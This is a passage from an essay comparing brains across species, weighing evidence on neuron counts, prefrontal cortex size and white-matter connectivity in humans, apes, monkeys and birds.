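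Neuron number explains part of the gap. A chimpanzee's brain is about 28 times as heavy as a raven's, which weighs roughly 15 g. But the chimpanzee's cortex has a predicted 7.7 billion neurons, only about six times as many as the 1.2 billion or so in the raven's pallium. Herculano-Houzel argues in *Numbers of neurons as biological correlates of cognitive capability* that such counts are a better guide to cognition than brain size. They are in this case, but they don't explain why a sixfold difference in neurons comes with no difference in performance.

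The simplest explanation is that the cylinder task is too easy. Kabadayi and colleagues place it among the less demanding tests of control, since the animal only has to hold back one useless movement. If ravens and chimpanzees both score near the maximum, the task cannot show which is more capable.

Parrots have plenty of pallial neurons and are among the best animals at turning down a small reward to get a larger one later. Yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that they did much worse than corvids on the cylinder task. This result further weakens the case for neuron count as a predictor, or perhaps for the task as a measure of self-control. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong scores from a small songbird. It seems unlikely that any brain measure would rank all these animals correctly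 by cylinder score. The score more plausibly depends on how a species usually handles food.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, investigated whether brains with different designs but equal numbers of neurons produce similar behaviour. To avoid laboratory tasks, its researchers searched journals for reports of how the four animals in the table and their close relatives behave in the wild. They wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Then 83 people, most of them paid online workers, rated the behaviour for "cognitive complexity" and said which kinds of behaviour were the best evidence of it.

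The larger-brained pair scored higher overall than the smaller-brained pair. Neither birds nor monkeys scored consistently higher. The monkeys scored about a point higher on finding their way and choosing shelter, while the birds did slightly better on social life. AI Impacts concluded that the survey weakly supports the view that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

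The advantage of the larger brains comes almost entirely from tool use, where the squirrel monkey and macaw led by about 3.7 points. On everything else, having twice as many neurons made no significant difference within birds or within monkeys, and sometimes the smaller-brained animal scored higher. The tool-use result is also uncertain, because the researchers found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and treated this as evidence that they don't. But grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and both animals are wary of new objects, so the difference in scores may have as much to do with temperament and gaps in the literature as with intelligence.

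Matching the animals by total neurons creates another difficulty. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, while most of a bird's are in the forebrain, so the two parrots must have had more neurons in the pallium than their matched monkeys had in the cortex. If those are the neurons that matter, the birds had the larger scale, and a tie would suggest that the primate design does slightly more with each neuron. The survey is too coarse to settle this, because its raters were not experts and read only short descriptions. It does make it harder to argue that either design is *vastly* better, but only for brains of this size, since no bird has anything like 16 billion neurons in its pallium.

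### What else comes with a big brain

Suppose that brain size does predict scores among monkeys and apes. Size might still be a stand-in for something else.

Differences in vision may well explain part of the link between brain size and test performance. DeCasien and colleagues note that visual areas take up more than half of the neocortex in some anthropoids, and that the relative sizes of two visual structures account for about 35–45% of the variation in relative brain size across species. Most tests require the animal to see small objects or follow a moving hand, so a species with sharper sight might pass more often without being any better at reasoning. The tests also suit primates because they usually involve reaching for food. Deaner's team argued that differences in perception could not easily account for their ranking, but they compared only primates, not elephants or birds.

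Body size also makes it hard to isolate the effect of brain size. In 1999 Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh analysed tests of 116 primates from 12 genera. Each animal learned which of two cues brought a reward, and then the experimenters reversed the rule. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues report that success after the reversal had a correlation of 0.83 with braincase volume and 0.87 with body size. A larger body presumably doesn't itself help an animal adapt to a new rule, so the correlation with brain volume is weak evidence on its own that larger brains do. Bigger primates also live longer. Van Schaik suggests in *Bigger is smarter* that a long life gives an animal more time to profit from being flexible, which would make lifespan part of why large brains evolved.

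DeCasien and colleagues go further and question whether "general intelligence" is a useful idea for comparing species. One brain network can serve many functions and one test can draw on many networks, so scores on different tests may correlate even if no single ability underlies them. Species with similar brain sizes can also differ in ways that match how they live. Chimpanzees, for instance, depend more on patchy food than bonobos do and have more accurate spatial memory. These are good reasons to distrust a single ranking of species, but they are less persuasive as an objection to scale, because having more neurons could improve many separate abilities at once.

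### Differences among people

Comparisons within a species avoid some of these problems. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues argue in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that members of one species have much the same senses and control of movement, so a link between brain size and test scores within a species is better evidence that size affects thinking. They report such links in humans, chimpanzees and a species of thrush.

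Among humans, people with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in a preregistered study of 13,608 British adults. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 4–6% of the variation in scores.

The correlation between brain volume and intelligence among people doesn't settle how much scale matters, because it comes nowhere near explaining the difference between people and apes. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of human brain volume is 130 ml. The average chimpanzee brain is 925 ml smaller than the average human brain, a difference of about seven standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.24, a brain that much smaller would predict a score 1.7 standard deviations lower,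 or about 26 IQ points. Plenty of people score 26 points below average, and they talk, count and learn from others.

That would refute the scale view only if the slope were the same among people as between species, and there is little reason to expect this. Brain size varies little among people, so other influences can swamp its effect. The same narrow range weakened Sherwood's argument from people with bigger brains. Volume may also be a poor measure of scale within a species, as the neuron counts in women suggested. If Herculano-Houzel's threshold exists, all healthy people have crossed it.

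The correlation of 0.24 does not prove the scale view either. Good health and nutrition in childhood might produce both a slightly larger brain and slightly better scores, in which case brain size need not have affected the scores. The correlation is also compatible with the organisation view. It does rule out the claim that volume neither affects test scores nor is connected with anything that does.

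### Hominins with large and small brains

If slightly larger brains gave individuals a slight advantage, brains should have grown gradually within hominin species, and Püschel and colleagues found this pattern in fossils. But increases in body size could also have produced some of that growth, and fossils provide no direct measure of cognition.

Beran and colleagues supplied some by extending their results to extinct hominins:

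reversal score = 0.05 × braincase volume in cm³ − 7.2

Using average brain volumes for living species, the formula gives a chimpanzee a score of 13 and a modern human 59. A Neanderthal scores 64, and Beran and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals may have been at least as flexible as modern humans. But the formula assumes that brain volume determines the score, so it can't test whether it does. The more elaborate estimates for extinct primates by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues have the same limitation.

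Neanderthals could be an excellent test of whether brain organisation matters, because their brains matched ours in size but not in shape. Modern human braincases are rounder, and DeCasien and colleagues report that the parietal and cerebellar regions are larger. If Neanderthals thought less well than we do, organisation must be part of the reason, and if they thought equally well, the difference in shape mattered little. But archaeologists disagree about whether, and how far, Neanderthal behaviour fell short of that of modern humans. The disappearance of the Neanderthals doesn't settle the question, since small numbers or bad luck could have wiped out an intelligent species.

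Two other hominins pose the opposite puzzle of small brains paired with apparently complex behaviour. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of roughly 420 ml and survived until some 50,000 years ago. Its discoverers found stone tools and animal bones in the same cave and credited it with toolmaking, hunting and fire. The evidence for toolmaking has held up best. Later work links the traces of fire to modern humans, who reached the cave afterwards, and the bones found near tools may come from scavenging rather than hunting. Making simple stone tools with an ape-sized brain is impressive, but australopiths had probably done it already.

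*Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star cave in South Africa, had a brain of about 460–610 ml and lived around 300,000 years ago, when other hominins had brains twice as large. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it had buried its dead and engraved the cave walls. Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied that natural processes could have covered the bodies, and that nobody had dated the marks or shown who made them. If the burials are genuine, a hominin with a brain not much bigger than a gorilla's did something that no living non-human ape does, and total brain size would be a poor guide to what hominins could do. The claim therefore needs strong evidence, and the evidence so far is too weak to support it.

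## Whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected

A neuron count for the whole cortex does not show whether the areas for planning and control grew more than the rest. Debate about this has mostly focused on the prefrontal cortex. In 1912 the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann reported that it made up 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, 2013) note that scientists have often attributed primates' higher cognitive skills to this kind of prefrontal expansion.

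Brodmann identified the prefrontal cortex under a microscope by its fourth layer, which contains many small, densely packed neurons. Anatomists call this cortex *granular* because the neurons make it look grainy. The motor areas behind it lack a clear fourth layer. According to the review *The prefrontal cortex: from monkey to man*, Brodmann's percentages are shares of the cortical surface. Most later studies measured volume or counted neurons instead.

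Another review, *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, gives nearly the same shares, 28.5% for humans and 11.3% for macaques, and argues that the human brain is not just a scaled-up monkey brain. But these proportions alone don't show whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than allometry predicts, which is the question in dispute.

### Studies that found an ordinary size

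*Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex* (Semendeferi, Lu and colleagues, 2002) used MRI scans to measure the whole frontal cortex and found that it took up about the same share of the cortex in humans as in great apes. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* puts the human share at 37–39%. In a later summary, Semendeferi and colleagues (2011, *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole sets humans apart from great apes*) describe the human frontal lobe as more than three times the size of a great ape's, but no larger than expected for a brain of human size.

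The frontal lobe includes the motor areas, however, so its share can stay the same while the prefrontal share grows. Later measurements by Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, suggest that this happened. The primary motor cortex makes up 6.0% of cortical grey matter in chimpanzees and 2.2% in humans, a drop of nearly four percentage points. The prefrontal share is about three points higher in humans, so the two changes almost cancel. Schoenemann, in *Inferences about Prefrontal Cortex Size in Humans*, also starts from how the motor and premotor areas scale. (The premotor areas, just ahead of the primary motor cortex, help to prepare movements.)

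Different parts of the prefrontal cortex may also have changed in different ways. Semendeferi's group found that area 10, at the front of the brain, is enlarged in humans, while area 13, on the underside of the frontal lobe, is smaller than expected. As a share of the whole brain, area 10 is twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

In *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, Barton and Venditti (2013) make the broadest case against a special enlargement. They applied phylogenetic methods to five independent datasets to compare the frontal lobes, and specific regions within them, with other brain structures. Human frontal regions were as large as expected. They also estimated how fast relative frontal size had changed on each branch of the primate family tree. The rate on the human branch was unremarkable, and some other branches changed significantly faster. Human frontal volume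 grew quickly, but the rest of the brain grew with it, and frontal neurons became less densely packed.

Jeroen Smaers, an anthropologist at Stony Brook University, objected in a letter that not all the data supported this conclusion. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Reply to Smaers*, accused him of contradicting himself, because he had also written that recent studies found the human frontal lobe no larger than expected. His two claims may be compatible, since a frontal lobe of the expected size can contain an unusually large part.

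Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells instead. They cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into 2 mm slabs and applied the isotropic fractionator. They defined the prefrontal region as everything in front of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. This region held about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates. Its grey and white matter also had the volumes expected from the cell counts. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex stands out for its absolute number of neurons, not its relative volume.

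### Studies that found an enlargement

Passingham and Smaers (2014), in *Is the prefrontal cortex especially enlarged in the human brain*, compared the prefrontal cortex with the primary sensory and motor areas. According to Donahue's team, Passingham and Smaers fitted a line relating prefrontal cortex to primary visual cortex in non-human primates and found that humans lay above it.

In *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017) tested whether great apes and humans fall on the same scaling line as other primates. They used Brodmann's measurements of nine species and a dataset of Smaers's own. To cover more species, Smaers had approximated prefrontal volume by adding up brain slices from the frontal pole backwards, which tends to underestimate the enlargement in apes and humans.

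In the statistical test, each group's line had the same slope but could have a different height. On logarithmic axes, a higher parallel line means the region is larger by the same factor at every brain size. Separate lines for humans, great apes and other primates fitted the data better than one steeper line for all of them.

The team also estimated when the changes took place. The answer depends on which area serves as the comparison:

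- Compared with the frontal motor areas, the prefrontal cortex expanded in the ancestors of all apes, about 30–19 million years ago.
- Compared with the primary visual cortex, it expanded in the ancestors of great apes and humans, about 19–15 million years ago.
- Compared with other association areas, it expanded on the human line, within the last six million years.

So by this analysis, humans share much of their enlargement with chimpanzees and gorillas.

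The sample is weak because the chimpanzee is the only great ape in Brodmann's data, so the "great ape" and "human" lines each rest on a single species. Smaers and colleagues say their significant results have high "observed power", but this figure is calculated from the p-value and adds no information to it. Brodmann's 29% for humans also looks high. Donahue's team measured 21% with a similar definition and 26% with a wider one, while their chimpanzee figure matched Brodmann's 17%. An inflated human value would make humans look exceptional in any analysis that used it.

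Donahue's team measured far more individuals but only three species: 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques, all scanned with MRI. They used three boundaries for the prefrontal cortex. The conservative one includes granular cortex and areas with a faint fourth layer. The liberal one adds areas that lack that layer but seem to be involved in cognition. They had too little functional evidence to draw the liberal boundary in chimpanzees. The third is a flat plane at the front end of the corpus callosum, much like the one Gabi's team used.

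| Prefrontal share | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, conservative boundary | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Grey matter, liberal boundary | 26% | – | 14% |
| Grey matter, ahead of corpus callosum | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| White matter, ahead of corpus callosum | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The prefrontal cortex's share of grey matter is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For white matter, the ratios are 2.4 and 1.7. Donahue and colleagues describe the human prefrontal cortex as "disproportionately large". The chimpanzee figures are less certain than the human ones because the team transferred the prefrontal boundary from a 1950 atlas and partly drew it by eye. The scans also lost some signal on the underside of the frontal lobe in chimpanzees and macaques.

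### The exchange between Barton and Montgomery and Donahue's team

In their letter, Barton and Montgomery accept that the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of the brain in humans than in other primates, and say that nobody disputes this. They object to Donahue's team inferring from it that the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large. Brain size predicts the prefrontal share even among non-human primates, so allometry could explain the human share.

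Barton and Montgomery then question whether the extra tissue adds any function. Signals have further to travel in a bigger brain, so keeping distant areas connected without slowing the signals may take bigger cells and disproportionately more white matter. On this account, the human prefrontal cortex could be proportionally larger without having any more influence over the rest of the brain. They point out that white matter showed the largest differences between species in Donahue's data, as they would expect.

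Donahue and colleagues had already conceded that three species are too few to fit a reliable line for non-human primates, so they could not test whether humans depart from it. But they argue that if the prefrontal cortex grows faster than other areas as primate brains get bigger, then a human prefrontal cortex of the size the trend predicts has still expanded more than those areas.

In its reply to the letter, the team put definitions aside and pointed to what the human prefrontal cortex and other association areas can do. Apes and monkeys have language, symbolic and numerical thought, social cognition and abstract reasoning to a lesser degree, if at all. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a prefrontal cortex of ordinary proportions might support these abilities once it was big enough. Barton and Montgomery argue only that the extra tissue *may* have no effect on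 function, and they have not shown that it has none.

Barton and Montgomery's explanation of the white matter is also incomplete. If longer distances in a bigger brain required more white matter everywhere, the ratio of white to grey matter across the whole cortex should be higher in humans than in chimpanzees. In Donahue's data, it is 0.87 in humans and 0.89 in chimpanzees. In front of the corpus callosum, however, it is 0.68 in humans and 0.46 in chimpanzees. The extra white matter therefore seems specific to some regions, including the prefrontal cortex. Barton and Montgomery allow for different scaling rules in different regions, but then they need evidence that the prefrontal rule is steep enough to explain the difference.

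The size of the white-matter difference is uncertain. Gabi's team found that the prefrontal region held 5.5% of white matter in humans and 4.5% in macaques, a ratio of 1.2, compared with Donahue's 2.4. Gabi's figures come from one hemisphere per species, so Donahue's are probably better for volume.

The composition of the extra white matter is also unclear. Donahue and colleagues suggest it may reflect more incoming fibres, more fibres between prefrontal areas, thicker fibres or more branching. In the one human cortex that Ribeiro's team examined, prefrontal axons were the thinnest on average, and a larger fraction of neurons sent fibres through the white matter in prefrontal cortex than in other regions. The thinness of the axons makes thicker fibres a less likely explanation, but the study did not compare humans with other species.

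### Where the boundary lies

The corpus callosum is a convenient landmark for the back of the prefrontal cortex because anatomists can find it in any primate without a microscope, but the actual boundary is not a flat plane. In Donahue's human scans, the region ahead of the corpus callosum had 77 ml of grey matter, compared with 105 ml inside the conservative boundary and 131 ml inside the liberal one.

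Where the prefrontal boundary is drawn helps to explain why the prefrontal share of human cortical neurons is so low in some studies. Ribeiro's team cut the right cortex of a 65-year-old woman into 101 sections and counted the 17 in front of the corpus callosum as prefrontal. These held 10.0% of the cortex's grey matter and 7.6% of its neurons. This boundary leaves out the rear of the prefrontal cortex but includes the frontal pole, where human cortical neurons are sparsest.

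Placing the boundary further back makes the human prefrontal cortex much larger. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the frontal lobe holds 34% of cortical neurons and that 85% of these are prefrontal, or 29% of the cortical total. But the study behind these figures counted the premotor areas as prefrontal. With 16 billion neurons in the cortex, the human prefrontal cortex has about 1.2 billion neurons by the narrower definition and 4.6 billion by the broader one.

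If the plane lowered the prefrontal share equally in every species, it would not affect the comparison between them. Smaers and colleagues and Donahue and colleagues both say that it lowers the human share most. The measurements support this only partly. Compared with the conservative boundary, the plane yields 26% less prefrontal grey matter in humans, 20% less in chimpanzees and 24% less in macaques. The human share is about 1.6 times the macaque's with either boundary, but its ratio to the chimpanzee's is 1.1 with the plane and 1.2 with the conservative boundary.

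The bias is larger if the liberal boundary is right, at 41% for humans and 30% for macaques, though Donahue and colleagues admit that choosing which areas to add took subjective judgement. Using a flat plane therefore greatly affects the estimate of the absolute number of prefrontal neurons, but has less effect on whether humans differ from macaques.

Even studies that use the same landmark disagree. The human region ahead of the corpus callosum contains 15% of cortical grey matter in Donahue's scans but 10% in the counts by Ribeiro's and Gabi's teams. The angle of the cut may explain part of this difference, because Ribeiro's team cut at right angles to the longest axis of the hemisphere, while Donahue's team aligned the brains by internal landmarks. The difference of five percentage points between methods is larger than any difference between humans and chimpanzees in Donahue's grey-matter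 table.

### What to compare it with

The choice of reference region can reverse the answer. Donahue's average volumes make it possible to draw a line through macaques and chimpanzees, extend it to humans and see how much prefrontal grey matter it predicts. Using the conservative boundary, the results are:

| Reference region | Predicted for humans | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
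| Rest of the cortex | 122 ml | 105 ml | 0.86 |
| Primary visual cortex | 82 ml | 105 ml | 1.28 |
| Primary motor cortex | 32 ml | 105 ml | 3.3 |

A line through two species has no measure of error, so none of these ratios is a serious estimate. They do show that the same 105 ml can be smaller than expected, somewhat larger or far larger, depending on the comparison. The motor result is the least reliable. Macaques have a very small motor cortex, perhaps because they have small bodies, and the three species do not fall on one line.

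Smaers and colleagues defend comparing the amount of prefrontal cortex with sensory areas on the grounds that these areas supply it with information. Signals enter through the primary sensory areas, association areas combine them, and the prefrontal cortex then controls what happens to the result. The comparison seems a reasonable measure of how much tissue is available for control, but it also favours their conclusion. In Donahue's data, the primary visual cortex grows slowly as the cortex gets bigger, with an exponent of 0.53, so almost any association area would look enlarged next to it.

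Comparing the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex can hide its expansion, because the rest includes association areas in the parietal and temporal lobes, which are also large in humans and may have expanded with it. The comparison with the visual cortex therefore mainly shows that association cortex outgrew sensory cortex, for which the evidence is fairly good. It is harder to establish whether the prefrontal cortex outgrew the other association areas.

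Smaers and colleagues also compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex. In their own data, the difference between humans and other primates was not quite significant for grey matter (p = 0.061) but was significant for white matter (p = 0.027). In Brodmann's data it was clearly significant (p = 0.007), though that result depends on his high figure for humans.

The result also depends on which species the line is fitted to. Smaers's team fitted theirs to primates other than great apes and humans. If great apes share the enlargement, including them makes the line steeper and hides the enlargement in humans. But excluding them makes humans look exceptional if the steeper line is the correct one for primates in general. No living primate has a brain between a gorilla's and a human's in size, so it is hard to tell whether prefrontal size follows a single steep line or rises in steps.

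### Volume or neurons

In Gabi's measurements, the region ahead of the corpus callosum held 10% of human grey matter, compared with an average of 7.6% in two macaque species. In the same brains, it held 8% of human cortical neurons, compared with 7.35% in the macaques. The human share is about a third larger by volume but less than a tenth larger by neuron number. The measurements cover only one hemisphere from each species, so the difference in neuron share could easily be chance.

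Prefrontal volume can increase without a matching increase in neurons because neurons are sparse at the front of the human brain. Barton and Venditti likewise found that frontal volume rose as frontal neuron density fell. If cognition depends on the number of neurons, the larger volume is no special expansion. Donahue and colleagues reply that the extra volume probably contains more synapses and more elaborate dendrites, which could increase what each neuron does. Neuron counts and volume measurements can't settle whether this is true.

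This choice explains more of the conflict between Gabi's team and Donahue's than the boundary does, at least for the comparison with macaques. It would help to count neurons inside Donahue's conservative boundary in several individuals of each species, including great apes.

### A map across three species

Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025), in *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, tried to match brain regions across species. They took MRI scans of ten humans, ten chimpanzees and ten Japanese macaques and divided each brain into the same 39 regions, using published atlases that they adjusted to match each other. They then used a computer to stretch each brain image to fit an average of the three species, while keeping matching regions aligned.

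The upper, middle and lower frontal regions took up a significantly larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. From the published volumes, their combined share is 11.3% in humans, 7.9% in chimpanzees and 6.0% in macaques. Parts of the parietal and temporal lobes were also larger in humans, including areas that people use to work out what others are thinking. The orbitofrontal region, on the underside of the frontal lobe, took up a smaller share in humans (2.3%) than in chimpanzees (2.8%) or macaques (3.0%). Including it raises the frontal shares to 13.7% in humans, 10.6% in chimpanzees and 9.0% in macaques.

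Amano and colleagues suggest that the enlargement may underlie planning, toolmaking and language. However, they divided each region's volume by that of the whole brain, so Barton and Montgomery's objection applies here too. A line through their macaque and chimpanzee averages predicts about 150 ml for the four frontal regions in humans. The measured volume is 170 ml, only about 13% above this rough prediction, although the regions' share of brain volume is 28% larger in humans than in chimpanzees.

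The boundaries follow the folds of the brain, which may not match the borders between cell types, and macaques lack several of the grooves that mark these regions in humans. The frontal regions also probably include premotor cortex, since the team defined them as the frontal lobe without the strip that contains the primary motor cortex. The share of white matter was about the same in all three species, but the study treated all white matter as one region, so it can't confirm or refute Donahue's result for prefrontal white matter.

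Fossils are unlikely to settle the question. Bruner (2017), in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*, notes that all human species of the last two million years have a similar pattern of frontal grooves, and that the fossil record had provided no evidence of special frontal evolution.

### What each answer would mean for cognition

Most of the difference in size between human and chimpanzee prefrontal cortex comes from the size of the whole cortex, whichever side is right. Within Donahue's conservative boundary, humans have 4.5 times as much prefrontal grey matter as chimpanzees. They have 3.8 times as much grey matter in the whole cortex, and the prefrontal share of it is about 1.2 times as large. With a chimpanzee's share, a human would have about 89 ml of prefrontal grey matter instead of 105 ml, so the larger cortex alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference.

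If Barton and his colleagues are right, the remaining fifth also results from brain growth, and no separate change in how the prefrontal cortex develops is needed to explain its size. Human planning and control might still depend on the extra prefrontal tissue, as Gabi's emphasis on absolute neuron numbers implies, but any primate with a brain as large as ours should have about as much of it. This would fit the scale view well but would not prove it, since a prefrontal cortex of ordinary size could still have unusual connections or cells.

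If Smaers and his colleagues are right, organisation changed as well, in a direction that plausibly favoured planning and control. Great apes share the prefrontal enlargement relative to the visual cortex, but they do not have language. That enlargement might help explain why apes show more self-control than monkeys, but it can't by itself explain what separates humans from apes. An explanation of that difference has to rely on the later expansion relative to other association areas, for which the evidence is thinner, or on the white matter.

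Both sides doubt that the prefrontal cortex could explain human cognition on its own. Barton and Venditti recommend studying networks spread across the brain instead of the frontal lobes in isolation. Smaers and colleagues suggest that an enlarged prefrontal cortex may send fibres to new targets, or more fibres to existing ones, and so gain influence over other areas. If so, a modest increase in its relative size could have large effects on cognition, depending on where those fibres go.

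## How connections between cortical areas differ in humans

Volume measurements can't show whether an enlarged prefrontal cortex sends its fibres to new targets, so researchers have to map which areas connect, and how strongly, in humans and other primates.

### Tracing fibres from the movement of water

In monkeys, anatomists can inject a tracer into one area, wait while neurons carry it along their axons, and look for it elsewhere in the brain. This method is too invasive for people or apes, so comparisons with humans mostly rely on diffusion MRI, which works on both living and preserved brains.

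Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through tissue. Rilling (2010), in *Searching for Human Brain Specializations with Structural and Functional Neuroimaging*, explains that myelin repels water, so water in white matter moves more easily along axons than across them. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and software estimates the main direction of movement in each. A *tractography* program then starts at a chosen point and follows the estimated directions in short steps, drawing a line called a streamline. Deterministic programs always follow the best estimate. Probabilistic programs pick from the range of plausible directions and repeat the process thousands of times, and researchers treat the number of streamlines that reach a target as the strength of the connection.

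A streamline is an inferred path, though, and the number of streamlines is not the number of axons. Each voxel contains many axons, which may run in several directions. If a small bundle crosses a larger one, a program that follows only the main direction misses the small bundle, so a real connection looks absent. A program can also switch from one bundle to another and report a connection that doesn't exist. *Parallel trends in cortical gray and white matter architecture and connections* (Zikopoulos, García-Cabezas and Barbas, 2018) warns about such false pathways and adds that little is known about how well these methods capture the connections of the human brain. Comparing species is riskier still, because a voxel of a given size covers a larger part of a small brain.

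### The arcuate fasciculus

The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that curves from the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe. In the classic account of language, it carries signals from Wernicke's area to Broca's area, for instance when someone repeats a word they have just heard. One branch starts in the superior temporal gyrus, the top ridge of the temporal lobe, and links sounds to speech movements. Another starts in the middle temporal gyrus, the ridge below, and has a role in word meaning and grammar.

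In 2008 Rilling's team compared the arcuate in ten people, four chimpanzees and three macaques, using a program that could follow fibres through crossings. In macaques, the strongest route between auditory and frontal cortex was a separate, lower pathway. In chimpanzees the arcuate was stronger, but it connected mainly with the parietal lobe and hardly at all with the middle temporal gyrus. In humans it reached well into the middle and inferior temporal gyri, especially on the left. Rilling, Glasser and colleagues later scanned 26 people and 26 chimpanzees for *Continuity, divergence, and the evolution of brain language pathways*, and again concluded that the arcuate had changed more in human evolution than the lower pathway. *A comprehensive atlas of white matter tracts in the chimpanzee* also found that the chimpanzee's arcuate stopped at the superior temporal gyrus, and most researchers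 came to regard the middle temporal branch as uniquely human.

Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, challenged that view with much better images. They scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, spending about 90 hours on each. The scans had voxels 0.5 mm wide and up to 46 times the detail of earlier chimpanzee scans. Using probabilistic tractography, they found a weak middle temporal branch in all 20 animals. The superior branch was 14 times stronger than the middle one on the left and 45 times stronger on the right. In 20 people, the middle branch was instead stronger than the superior one, by 6.3 times on the left and 2.5 times on the right.

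These figures imply that the strength of the middle branch relative to the superior one is roughly a hundred times greater in humans. Comparing two branches within the same brain cancels out some of the differences between scans, but the humans were scanned alive, with voxels 1.3 mm wide. A hundredfold difference in streamlines also need not mean a hundredfold difference in axons.

Whether every chimpanzee appears to have the branch depends on how one treats rare streamlines. In the probabilistic analysis, the team launched 20,000 streamlines from each voxel of a starting region of about 1,000 voxels, and counted a connection as robust if at least 50 reached their target across both hemispheres. When they picked out the bundle by hand from deterministic streamlines, they found it in only 9 of 39 hemispheres. A weak branch still seems more likely than none, which would mean that human evolution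 strengthened an existing connection. A second deterministic analysis gave the same pattern as the probabilistic one, and the fibres are visible in the raw colour maps.

Macaques seem to lack the branch. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus* describes a study that combined diffusion MRI with single-neuron tracing in four macaques. The study also found that the human bundle extends further into the middle temporal gyrus than the macaque one. The agreement is reassuring because the tracing doesn't share the errors of tractography.

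The function of the stronger branch is less clear. Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2017), in *Neurocomputational Consequences of Evolutionary Connectivity Changes in Perisylvian Language Cortex*, used simulated language areas to suggest how richer arcuate connections could support verbal working memory. The arcuate is also unlikely to be the only difference. Radboud University's *Connectivity of language areas unique in the human brain* describes a comparison with chimpanzees that also found expanded connections within the human temporal lobe. Vitoria Piai, one of the researchers, cautions that the findings are purely anatomical and provide little evidence about function.

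### Comparing the whole cortex

In *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2019) looked for differences without choosing a bundle in advance. They scanned 57 women and 20 female chimpanzees and divided each cortex into 72 matching areas. They found 344 connections in at least 60% of each group. Another 33 were present in at least 60% of the women and in no chimpanzee, while only three showed the opposite pattern.

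Of the 33 connections found only in humans, 31 stayed within one hemisphere, 24 linked association areas with each other, and nine joined areas involved in language. The median length of the human-only connections was 74 mm, compared with 36 mm for those shared with chimpanzees. Ardesch and colleagues also measured the *centrality* of the shared connections, which is high when many of the shortest routes through the network use a connection. Connections between association areas that combine several senses were 17% more central in humans than in chimpanzees, while those between primary areas were 43% less central. They infer that human evolution favoured combining information.

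Some of the 33 connections found only in humans may also exist in chimpanzees but have gone undetected. For example, some join Broca's area to the middle and inferior temporal gyri in the left hemisphere, close to where Becker's team later found weak fibres in chimpanzees. The count also depends on how researchers divide the cortex. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* used 114 areas and reports 23 connections specific to humans and six specific to chimpanzees. Without a third species for comparison, researchers can't tell whether humans gained a connection or chimpanzees lost it.

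Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, included a third species. They compared 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques, and described each point on the cortex by its connections with 18 bundles that all three species have. For each point on the human cortex, they then searched the whole chimpanzee or macaque cortex for the point with the most similar profile. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its basic form is

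D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the human point's connections that run through bundle i, and qᵢ is the share at the other species' point. Identical profiles give zero. Suppose there were only two bundles and a human point had half its connections in each. A chimpanzee point with a 40:60 split would give D = 0.02, while a 5:95 split would give 0.83.

The connections of the middle temporal gyrus matched those of other primates least well, because of the arcuate fasciculus. The match was also poor where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, particularly on the right. In humans, a bundle from the visual pathway reaches this area, which is active when people think about what others believe. The upper part of the frontal lobe, which has unusually strong links with the parietal lobe, was also a poor match. Near Broca's area, however, humans differed clearly from macaques but not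 from chimpanzees. Bryant and colleagues conclude that the frontal changes came first, in the ancestors of apes, and the temporal changes came later, in the human line. They argue against treating the prefrontal cortex as the main explanation for human uniqueness.

*Comparative Analysis of the Macroscale Structural Connectivity* also found that several prefrontal regions have kept significant parts of their wiring since humans and macaques diverged. But the difference in the upper frontal lobe means that some frontal changes happened after the human line began. The profiles are made of shares, so Barton and Montgomery's objection to prefrontal shares also applies to them.

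### Why a larger brain can't keep the same wiring

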